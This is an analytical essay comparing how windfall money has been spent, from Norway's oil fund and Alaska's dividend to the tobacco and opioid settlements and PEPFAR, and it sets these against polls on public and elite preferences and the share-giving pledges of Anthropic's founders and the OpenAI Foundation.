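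The government may spend roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, which the finance ministry put at 4% when the rule began in 2001 and at 3% from the 2018 budget. A majority in parliament could drop this guideline, but successive governments have broadly followed it. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* puts the actual return from 1998 to 2025 at 4.3% a year after inflation and costs, so the fund has grown even as the state has drawn on it. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) puts the fund's value at the end of September 2026 at 22,014 billion kroner, which is more than $2 trillion, or nearly 4 million kroner for each Norwegian.

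A percentage-based rule lets spending grow as fast as the fund. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* shows planned spending of oil money rising from 410 billion kroner in 2024 to 579 billion in 2026. This planned spending rises from 21.5% to 26.8% of the government's budget but stays below 3% of the fund. For 2027 the government proposed 608.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026), and a budget deal in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026).

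This makes public services depend on stock markets. Between February and April 2025 the fund lost about 2,000 billion kroner, more than three times what the government planned to spend from it that year. The finance ministry therefore wants to spend about 2.7% of the fund in normal years, to leave room to spend more in a crisis. The fund has clearly succeeded at saving, but it doesn't ensure that politicians spend the withdrawals well. The IMF (2025) thinks the rule has served Norway well, but it worries that spending tends to rise in good times and that tightening the 3% limit would do little to make the spending efficient. The Norwegian economist Martin Bech Holte argued in a 2025 bestseller that oil money had made the state wasteful and the country less productive.

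Norwegians also argue in public about what the fund should own. Since 2004 a Council on Ethics has recommended companies to exclude, and the fund has long avoided companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2025 its stakes in Israeli companies linked to the war in Gaza drew an outcry. The fund sold them, but the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, then asked for a review of the ethical rules, and the council's work stopped during the review. In October 2026 a commission proposed reviving the council and allowing investment in some makers of nuclear weapons (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that a member of the alliance couldn't invest in the companies behind its deterrent. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes his party needs to pass its budgets, were furious. The commission also wanted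 the central bank, which manages the fund, to take more responsibility for following up with companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026).

The government had not yet decided. It planned to consult the public before making a proposal, so critics would have months to object.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's first big oil windfall was a sale of drilling leases in 1969, which brought in $900 million, several times the state's annual budget. The legislature spent it within a few years, and many residents felt they had little to show for it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund whose principal the legislature can't spend. The governor, Jay Hammond, wanted residents to receive part of the earnings each year, partly so that they would defend the fund against politicians. The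 first payment, in 1982, was $1,000.

There is little evidence that Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend discourages work. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched its employment record before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours while others found jobs because residents had more to spend in local shops. The study covers only one unusual state, which also abolished its income tax in 1980, so it can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. It also provides little evidence about the effects of payments large enough to live on.

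Matthew Berman and Random Reamey (2016) estimated that Alaska's dividend keeps between 15,000 and 25,000 of the state's about 730,000 people out of poverty each year. Unlike the people of Campos, every eligible resident also knows exactly how much the state has paid.

Hammond was right that the dividend would have defenders, but they have not always won. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and two years later Governor Bill Walker halved the payment to $1,022 to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature could set any amount, regardless of the formula in state law. The next governor, Mike Dunleavy, won office promising a dividend of about $3,000 a person. In 2019 he tried to cut roughly 40% of the state university's public funding, but accepted a much smaller cut after protests and a campaign to remove him. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, an election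 year with high oil prices, and had fallen to $1,000 by 2025, when the old formula would have paid well over $3,000.

Money from the fund now pays for much of Alaska's government, so money paid out as dividends can't be spent on schools and roads. Cutting the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every resident, including children. Researchers at the University of Alaska found in 2016 that a cut would hurt poor households more than an income or sales tax raising the same sum. Legislators have still mostly preferred to cut the dividend, perhaps because well-off voters would pay more under an income tax.

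### The tobacco settlement

In 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes. Four other states had already settled for about $40 billion. The states had sued to recover what they spent treating sick smokers, and many of their attorneys general promised to use the money against smoking, though the agreement did not require it.

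The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that states allocated about 30% of their tobacco settlement money to health care between 2000 and 2005, 23% to closing budget gaps and only 3.5% to tobacco control. Niagara County in New York spent $700,000 on sprinklers for a public golf course. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, counted about $26 billion in settlement payments and tobacco taxes in the 2024 budget year. States still spent less than 3% of that on preventing smoking or helping people quit, roughly a fifth of what federal health officials recommended.

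Many states also sold bonds backed by future payments so that legislators could immediately spend money meant for later decades. Some of the bonds pay nothing until they mature, while the interest compounds. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2014 that states and other governments had raised about $3 billion from such bonds and promised to repay $64 billion. Those totals overstate the burden because repayment can be decades away, and a dollar borrowed at 7% grows to about $15 in 40 years. Borrowing also passed to investors the risk that falling cigarette sales would shrink the payments. But it left later legislators with the debt and little of the money, which is what Norway's rule is meant to prevent.

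Spending the money on things other than smoking prevention wasn't necessarily a waste. The states said they were recovering past medical costs, and taxpayers who had paid those costs might reasonably want the money back. But most of the money came from smokers, because the tobacco companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. That increase probably discouraged more smoking than the states' prevention programmes did.

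The settlement also required the companies to fund a national foundation to reduce smoking, and state legislatures couldn't divert its money. In its "truth" advertising campaign, the foundation told teenagers how the industry had manipulated them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2009) estimated that the campaign kept about 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. The money that elected officials did not control produced the better result, although public lawyers had negotiated the arrangement.

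### Opioid money with conditions

When states and local governments sued companies over the opioid epidemic, their lawyers had the tobacco settlement in mind. The settlements came to more than $50 billion, much of it spread over 18 years. The largest, with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, require governments to use at least 85% of the money to address the epidemic. The many approved uses include addiction treatment, the overdose antidote naloxone, and care for babies exposed to opioids in the womb. Many states set up advisory councils, some with seats for people who have been addicted or have lost relatives.

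The rules on disclosure are weaker. The national agreements require governments to report only what they spend on other purposes, and at first just a dozen states promised to publish everything. KFF Health News, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the charity Shatterproof, found that governments received more than $6 billion in 2022 and 2023. They had spent or committed about a third and saved another third. Nobody could trace the rest, mostly because the governments holding it had published no reports.

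The approved uses are also broad enough to cover much ordinary spending. Police departments have bought equipment with the money, and most states allow it to replace existing spending on treatment, so a county can follow the rules without helping any more people. In 2025 New Jersey's legislature gave $45 million of the state's settlement money to large hospital systems, over the objections of the attorney general who had helped win it. The decision had some justification, since the hospitals faced federal cuts and treated people with addictions.

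The safeguards have clearly kept more of the money for its intended purpose than in the tobacco case, but it is much less certain that they have saved lives. Overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, but they fell across most of the country regardless of how states spent their money, and changes in the fentanyl supply may explain much of the drop. More money was still coming, including up to $7.4 billion from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and the Sackler family who owned it, under a plan that a judge approved in November 2025.

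### An American programme against AIDS

Legislatures sometimes choose well without a windfall or a binding list of uses. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS, mostly in Africa, where only about 50,000 people were receiving drugs that suppress HIV. Congress passed the plan with large majorities from both parties. By 2024 the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people. Under Weisbrod's theory, such a programme would be left to charities because the median American voter gets little from it, but religious groups and AIDS campaigners had persuaded politicians that it was worth doing.

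Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) estimated PEPFAR's early effect from surveys covering more than 1.5 million adults in 27 African countries. The program had concentrated on nine of those countries.

| Yearly deaths per 1,000 adults | 2003 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine PEPFAR focus countries | 8.3 | 4.1 | −4.2 |
| Eighteen other countries | 8.5 | 6.8 | −1.7 |

The simple difference-in-differences estimate is 2.5 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 adults. After adjusting for other differences, Bendavid and colleagues estimate about 740,000 deaths prevented between 2004 and 2008. The US government didn't pick the countries at random, and it may have favoured places that could use the money well, but the chosen countries and the comparison countries had almost the same death rate at the start.

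The US State Department credits PEPFAR with saving about 26 million lives at a cost of around $120 billion, or roughly $4,600 a life, which is similar to the best charities. The estimate of lives saved comes from a model and depends on how much treatment other donors and African governments would have paid for without American help. Even if PEPFAR saved only a quarter as many lives, few programmes would compare with it.

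PEPFAR also wasted money for political reasons. Congress at first required that a third of the prevention budget be spent on promoting abstinence and fidelity, as religious conservatives wanted. Nathan Lo, Anita Lowe and Eran Bendavid (2016) found that $1.4 billion of this spending had no detectable effect on sexual behaviour. Congress relaxed the requirement in 2008, after five years.

### The aid cuts of 2025

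On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in new foreign aid. Within days the State Department told most existing programmes to stop work, interrupting PEPFAR, the American HIV programme that had run for 22 years under four presidents. The department soon exempted lifesaving HIV treatment, but some clinics had already dismissed staff and payments were slow to resume. By March the administration had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency, which closed in July. Congress, which had already approved the money, later cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid at the president's request but spared PEPFAR. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold another $4 billion while a lawsuit continued.

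Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (*Lancet*, 2025) projected that the cuts to USAID could cause 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They estimated how death rates had varied with American aid in 133 countries, then assumed that the cuts would last and nobody would replace the money. Such comparisons can overstate the effect of aid by including improvements that had other causes, so the figure may well be too high. The United Nations' AIDS agency projected about 4 million extra AIDS deaths by 2029 if American support for HIV programmes ended completely. That support did not end completely, and Congress still approved several billion dollars for HIV in early 2026. Both projections are better read as estimates of what was at stake than as forecasts.

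Private donors replaced very little of the lost American aid. Former USAID staff set up Project Resource Optimization, which identified the cancelled programmes that saved the most lives per dollar and looked for donors to fund them. It had raised about $110 million by the end of 2025. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that American health aid fell by more than $9 billion that year, so this covered about 1% of the cut. The Gates Foundation's entire annual budget is roughly as large as the cut, and most of it was already committed. AI shares worth $75 billion, paying out 5% a year, could have covered about two fifths of the cut.

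The rescued programmes were probably much better than the average cancelled programme, so donors may have saved more than 1% of the lives at risk. The donors could act within weeks, without waiting for Congress. African governments also contributed money. Nigeria's legislature alone added $200 million to its health budget, nearly twice what the rescue project raised.

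## What the rich, the public and technology founders prefer

Private donors replaced little of the cancelled American aid, partly because they had far less money than Congress. Rich Americans also tend to prefer other causes, such as universities, hospitals and museums.

### What large gifts pay for

Researchers at Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy estimated how American households divided their donations in 2005. Households earning over $1 million gave about a quarter of their donations to education, about a quarter to health, 15% to the arts and 4% to charities that provide basic needs such as food and shelter. Households earning under $100,000 gave 10% to basic needs and about two thirds to religion.

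The researchers also estimated how much giving helped poor people in other ways, such as through scholarships or free medical care. On a generous count, 31% of all household giving helped the poor. Programmes reserved for people with low incomes, such as Medicaid, take up roughly a sixth of the federal budget. But that sixth excludes Social Security, which keeps millions of old people out of poverty, so donors don't necessarily favour the poor more than Congress does.

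These figures are twenty years old and group people by income, which can be small for a founder with $50 billion in shares. The largest gifts are also hard to trace because donors often give to their own foundations first. The Giving Pledge is a promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, estimated that about 80% of what the pledge's first American signers had given had gone to private foundations.

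### Very wealthy people in Chicago

Pollsters rarely reach the very rich. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) surveyed 83 people from roughly the richest 1% of Americans, all in the Chicago area. They found them by matching a marketing company's list of wealthy households with a list of business executives. Experienced interviewers had to get past assistants and other gatekeepers, and about 37% of the people they approached took part. Half of the respondents had a net worth of at least $7.5 million.

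The table shows the share who agreed that the government should do each of these things. The figures for the public come from other surveys.

| | Wealthy | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Spend whatever it takes to give all children really good public schools | 35% | 87% |
| Set a minimum wage that keeps full-time workers' families out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| Provide national health insurance, paid for by taxes | 32% | 61% |
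| Provide jobs for people who can't find private ones | 8% | 53% |
| Redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich | 17% | 52% |

With only 83 people, chance could shift each figure for the wealthy by about 11 points, but every gap in the table is much larger than that. A bigger concern is that the sample came from one city and over-represented business executives. The interviews also took place in 2011, when many participants were worried about the federal deficit.

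More of the wealthy wanted to expand federal spending on infrastructure, scientific research and education than to cut it. Most also thought income differences were too large, though few wanted the government to reduce them. Someone with those views might pay for a school herself, so the survey is better evidence of what rich people want from government than of which purposes they value.

### Founders who would pay tax but distrust government

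Technology founders gave very different answers. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed 691 founders and chief executives in February 2017 and analysed the answers of those who were US citizens or residents. They also surveyed political donors and the general public. Respondents chose which of four combinations came closest to their own view.

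| | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, regulate business tightly | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, don't regulate tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Don't tax, but regulate tightly | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

The last column represents only about 70 people. Among the founders, 83% supported higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers.

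To test whether founders oppose regulation because it costs them money, Broockman and colleagues asked some of them whether Uber could fairly raise fares when demand is high, and others whether florists could fairly raise prices on a holiday. Nearly all the founders approved in both cases, while most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists were being unfair. Founders seem to like markets in general, though that doesn't rule out self-interest.

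Technology founders also preferred private management of social programmes. On a five-point scale, they rated privately run programmes about 0.4 points higher than government-run ones, whereas Democratic donors rated them 1.3 points lower. More founders disagreed than agreed that the government does a good job of running programmes for the poor. These answers don't show who founders think should choose the programmes' purposes. A founder could want Congress to decide that a city needs clinics but want a charity to run them.

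The respondents were very different from the leaders of today's AI companies. Researchers drew their names from a 2013 database, and only 16% of those invited replied. A typical respondent was a millionaire with about 100 employees. Their companies had raised $19.6 billion in total, about a quarter of the value of a 5% stake in Anthropic at a $1.5 trillion valuation.

The tax questions were also about income. A founder who never sells her shares may have little income to tax, so she could sincerely support higher income tax rates and still oppose a levy on her shares like the one Californians rejected in 2026. And a few people hold most of the AI fortunes, so the average view of several hundred founders is a poor guide to what those few will do. Only 9% of the founders had supported Donald Trump in 2016, but Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, spent more than $250 million helping to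 elect him in 2024.

### Equal shares or a larger total

Someone may oppose redistribution because he is selfish or because he thinks it leaves less in total. Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits (2015) used a game to separate these motives. A player divides real money with a stranger over many rounds, and the cost of giving changes each round.

Suppose the player has $60. In one round, each dollar she gives up provides $2 for the stranger, and in another it provides only 50 cents. This is how much four kinds of player would give up:

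| | $1 provides $2 | $1 provides 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about herself | $0 | $0 |
| Wants equal shares | $20, so each has $40 | $40, so each has $20 |
| Wants the largest total | $60, so the stranger has $120 | $0, so she keeps $60 |
| Weighs both goals | $30 | $30 |

A player who wants equality gives up more when giving is expensive, and a player who wants a large total gives up less. The researchers summarised each person's choices with the formula

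U = [αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ]^(1/p)

where x is what the player keeps and y is what the stranger gets. The weight α measures selfishness. It is 1 for someone who cares only about herself and ½ for someone who cares equally about both people. The number p measures the trade-off between equality and the total. It is close to 1 for someone who wants the largest total and far below zero for someone who insists on equal shares. The player in the last row, who gives up the same amount at any price, has a p of zero.

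The elite players were students at Yale Law School, which has produced many American politicians and judges. Harvard Law School's *Economic Inequality* gives the sample as 208 Yale students and 309 people from a national panel. Nearly 80% of the Yale students leaned towards a larger total, compared with about half of the national panel, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. Berkeley undergraduates fell in between, favouring a larger total by about three to two, Boston University reported. The Yale students were also more selfish than the panel. Those whose choices showed more concern for equality were more likely to go on to work for non-profits.

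Writing in Slate (2015), Fisman and Markovits argued that American governments have done little about inequality because the elites of both parties don't value equality. The game is weak evidence for this, because its players were students, most of whom were neither rich nor in office. Someone who wants a larger total can also be a good donor, since she might send her money to a poor country, where each dollar does much more good. The game can't test this, because every dollar in it has the same value no matter who receives it.

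### People who are actually rich

In *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with Americans in the top 5% by income and wealth and Americans in the other 95%. Participants decided how much to redistribute from a better-paid worker to a worse-paid one, and their choices set the workers' actual pay. Participants had no money of their own at stake, so selfishness can't explain their choices.

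The wealthy participants moved less money to the worse-paid worker than the general public did. Most of the difference came from people who had made their own fortunes, while those born into wealth chose much as the public did. Success may teach people that inequality is fair, or people who already think so may try harder to get rich. Either way, AI founders mostly made their own money, which puts them in the group that accepted the most inequality. They are also far richer than the typical member of the top 5%, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern holds among people that rich.

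Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2023) compared 93 countries and found that the wishes of poorer citizens predicted actual redistribution better than those of the rich or of middle-income citizens, whose wishes decide policy in median-voter models. This is only a correlation, and people may come to approve of whatever their country already does. But it counts against assuming that a government would allocate a windfall as its richest citizens wish.

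### Voluntary gifts to government

People sometimes give money to government voluntarily. In *Giving to government* (Li, Eckel and colleagues, 2011), participants could donate real money to government agencies or to private charities with similar missions in cancer research, disaster relief, education, and parks and wildlife. Some gave to the agencies, but the charities received more.

Part of the problem seems to be a lack of control over the money. In *Directed giving enhances voluntary giving to government* (2015), the same team found that people gave more than twice as much when they could pick a particular federal agency as when their gifts went to the government's general fund. Outside the laboratory, Americans can donate to the Treasury whenever they like, but Cole reports in *Treasury Donations Make Up Less Than One Forty-Thousandth of Voluntary Giving* that the record for a single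 year was just $7.75 million, in 2012.

This doesn't mean that people oppose taxes. A founder who gives $1 million to the Treasury changes almost nothing, while a tax makes everyone like her pay too, so she can reasonably vote for the tax without donating. The experiments do suggest that people would rather a windfall went to a named public purpose than into the general budget.

### Whom the public trusts

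In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 17% of Americans said they could trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. Trust in non-profits was higher, at 57%, in a 2024 survey by Independent Sector, which represents American non-profits.

Billionaires and AI companies don't benefit much from the distrust of government. In a January 2025 AP-NORC poll, about six in ten respondents said it is bad for a president to rely on billionaires for policy advice, and about one in ten said it is good. In a December 2025 poll by Blue Rose Research (2026), 64% chose a statement that America is "rigged for the elite" over one that it is mostly fair to people who work hard.

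Many people had no opinion of the AI companies. Later that month, Blue Rose Research found that 29% viewed OpenAI favourably and 36% unfavourably. For Anthropic, 8% had a favourable view, 13% had an unfavourable one and 79% gave no opinion.

When people have to choose in a poll, they tend to choose government. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49% said the government should generally have the final say in disputes with AI companies over safety, 15% said the companies should, and 35% weren't sure. Republicans and Democrats gave the government almost equal support, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). But safety is a matter of regulation, and someone could want the government to block a dangerous model without wanting it to spend the company's profits.

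### Polls on sharing AI wealth

Verasight also asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Half of the 1,690 respondents read that it came from "a Senator", and 69% of them supported it. The other half read that it came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and 64% supported it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among Republicans, though, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

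Public funds look less popular when a question mentions the government. In February 2025 Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) found 36% in favour of a sovereign wealth fund "owned by the federal government", 37% against and 27% not sure. Among those who chose a side, 49% were in favour, which is closer to how the other poll measured support, since it had no "not sure" option. The Napolitan question also didn't say where the money would come from, and taking it from AI companies may be part of the appeal. Only 10% of voters could correctly say what a sovereign wealth fund is, so many were probably reacting to the wording.

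Another poll let people choose any of seven things they would ask policymakers to do about AI. Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend was the most popular choice at 39.9%, followed by free retraining at 37.3%, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

CSAIP, a group that promotes policies for sharing the gains from AI, asked 56,000 Americans about 79 economic policies. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 had more supporters than opponents. Help for workers, such as retraining, was clearly more popular than new taxes or public ownership. People may therefore care more about what the money buys than about who owns the shares.

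None of these polls included a question on whether a founder or Congress should choose what an AI fortune pays for, and their results don't show whether the popular choice would work. Retraining did well in the last two polls, but in a large randomised trial of federal job training in the 2010s, researchers at Mathematica found no clear evidence that offering people funded training raised their earnings within 30 months. Donors can also misjudge what will work, as the Gates Foundation did with its teacher ratings.

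## What AI companies and their founders have committed

By early December 2026, AI companies and their founders had promised to give away shares worth roughly half a trillion dollars, although there was no deadline for handing over most of the money. Most polls about AI wealth ask instead what governments should take from the companies.

### The Windfall Clause

Before the AI fortunes existed, O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. They expected companies to sign more readily while such profits were still unlikely. OpenAI helped fund the work.

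What a company owed would depend on its yearly profit before tax as a share of world output. The report offers these rates as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the last $2,320 billion:

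0 + 24.12 + 464 = $488.12 billion

That is just under a tenth of its profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, estimates that such a promise would cost a company with a 1% chance of ever earning so much about $650 million, after discounting for the long wait. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. The low expected cost also helps directors defend the promise legally, even if it later becomes very expensive, because American courts judge a company's gifts by what its directors could reasonably expect when they agreed to them.

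The report leaves open who would give the money away. It sketches three possible bodies, including a panel of experts who would fund whatever did the most for human welfare and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might not sign without some influence over the spending. But they also suggested electing some of the decision-makers and giving an outside body the right to sue managers who misused the money.

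Critics asked why governments shouldn't simply tax such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a tax might be better. But a willing company can adopt their clause without the political majority that a tax requires, and the clause could send money to countries that have no power to tax an American company.

No major AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. Signing one would have produced almost nothing by 2026, because a company owes nothing until its annual profit passes about $120 billion, or 0.1% of the world's yearly output of around $120 trillion. Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. AI founders got rich through the price of their shares, long before their companies earned profits on that scale. O'Keefe and colleagues had foreseen this possibility. They thought a clause based on a company's market value looked especially promising,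 and described a version in which a company gives shares to a nonprofit once its value passes a set level.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's fund works a little like that version. The company began by committing 5% of its shares, and Anthropic says its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund differs greatly in that the board can decline to add anything and the recipient is a company that Anthropic owns.

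Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares. Anthropic based the 5% on the number of shares that existed in June. At the offer price of $83, the holding is worth $70 billion, or about 4.7% of the company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The percentage is lower probably because Anthropic has issued more shares since June.

According to TechCrunch, the baseline is the offer price, so the board could first add shares when the price reaches about $124.50. The extra 2% would then be worth around $45 billion. By December 4 the shares had already reached roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

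Anthropic has given only examples of what the fund might do, such as making large donations to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations". It is particularly concerned about workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That rule doesn't cover the company's other money, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

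Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. Anthropic later promised more detail on governance in the following months but had set no date for the first payment.

### The employee match and the founders' pledge

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme to donate their shares. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion of stock at $95 a share and that the company would add $53 billion. If those estimates are right, about two thirds of the pledged stock is matched three to one.

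Employees pay for their own pledges, but other stockholders share the cost of the match because each added share slightly reduces their stake in the company. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that Anthropic had shown prospective investors the expense before the offering, so buyers could take it into account.

The founders' pledge is larger than any of these. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counts about 1.69 billion shares held by the seven founders, who have each promised to give away 80% of their holding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". But in its share filing Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much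 at a time or to whom.

The table values each promise at the offer price and at the price in early December. The employee figures use TechCrunch's estimates.

| | Shares | At $83 | At $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Company match | about 560 million | $46 billion | $67 billion |
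| Founders' pledge | about 1,350 million | $112 billion | $162 billion |
| **Total** | **about 3 billion** | **$249 billion** | **$360 billion** |

The total rose by $111 billion in under three weeks, nearly as much as all American foundations give in a year, and it could fall just as fast. The three billion shares are about three times as many as Anthropic sold in its record offering, so donors who tried to sell quickly would push the price down and raise less than the total in the table.

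None of the donors can act at once. Most holders must wait up to 180 days from the prospectus of November 18, 2026, or until May 17, 2027, though the wait could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The Associated Press notes that many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring. The founders face a lock-up of up to 365 days, until November 18, 2027, with some shares released after about 180 days. After that, an employee can move shares into a donor-advised fund and leave them there, so charities may have to wait much longer than the donors.

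Anthropic has made some smaller commitments. Charities in the Bay Area are due to receive $50 million from the company through a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation holds, and the first $500,000 has already gone to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local causes. It has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. Another $150 million will pay for fellows who help nonprofits use AI, which may also bring Anthropic customers.

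### Giving away shares and keeping the votes

Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep power over the company even if they give away most of their shares, which would normally make them lose it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to any profit. A company owned by the seven founders holds this share. According to Sataua, each founder keeps a say in how it votes as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the time of the offering, so they could give away the other 98%.

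Anthropic's founders don't fully control the company, because a separate trust whose members have no financial stake in it generally elects and removes a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

The founders' voting control also affects the Public Benefit Fund. Outside stockholders have little chance of outvoting them, so they would have trouble blocking a grant, whether it was wasteful or just generous at their expense. The pledge will do little to satisfy critics who mainly object to the power of rich donors, because it reduces the founders' wealth but leaves their control of the company almost untouched.

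### How OpenAI's foundation got its stake

OpenAI's promise has a firmer legal basis, because a charity already owns the shares. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

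In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and was by then suing it, objected, as did former employees and many charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. OpenAI backed down and left the nonprofit in control, but in October 2025 it removed the caps on investors' profits. It gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

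Whether this exchange was good for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If it does moderately well, 26% of the company is worth more than all profits above a very high cap. If it makes the extreme profits that the Windfall Clause was meant for, the old arrangement would probably have given the nonprofit far more.

Olson (2026) explains in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's board. When the restructuring closed, however, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the people who decide how quickly the foundation should sell its OpenAI shares therefore also have duties to the company.

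The stake has grown since then. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put it at about $220 billion in May, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $850 billion. Olson still gave $130 billion in October, but that figure is probably out of date, since it matches the company's 2025 valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI had not yet gone public, so there was no daily market price to check these estimates against.

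### What the OpenAI Foundation is paying for

When OpenAI restructured, its foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, which means preparing society for the risks of AI. It gave no deadline. The first plan with a date came in March 2026, when the foundation's chairman wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including the first part of the $25 billion (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

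The health programme starts with Alzheimer's disease, open medical data and deadly diseases that receive too little funding. Its head, Jacob Trefethen, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in effective altruism. The resilience programme covers children's use of AI, defences against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. The foundation also plans to spend on jobs and community groups.

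The foundation's model safety programme will support independent tests of AI systems and stronger industry standards, both of which could reduce OpenAI's sales. But the foundation's wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI's shares, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. The tests might still be good, but a tester who hopes for another grant has some reason to go easy on OpenAI, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

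The grants it had made by the time of that plan were small. In December 2025, a $50 million fund for community groups made its first awards, giving 208 American nonprofits a total of $40.5 million to spend as they liked. That is about 0.02% of a $220 billion stake.

### The dispute over slow payout

Even the planned $1 billion is less than half a percent of the stake. A private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out about $11 billion a year, but OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, and public charities have no minimum payout. At $1 billion a year, meeting the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years.

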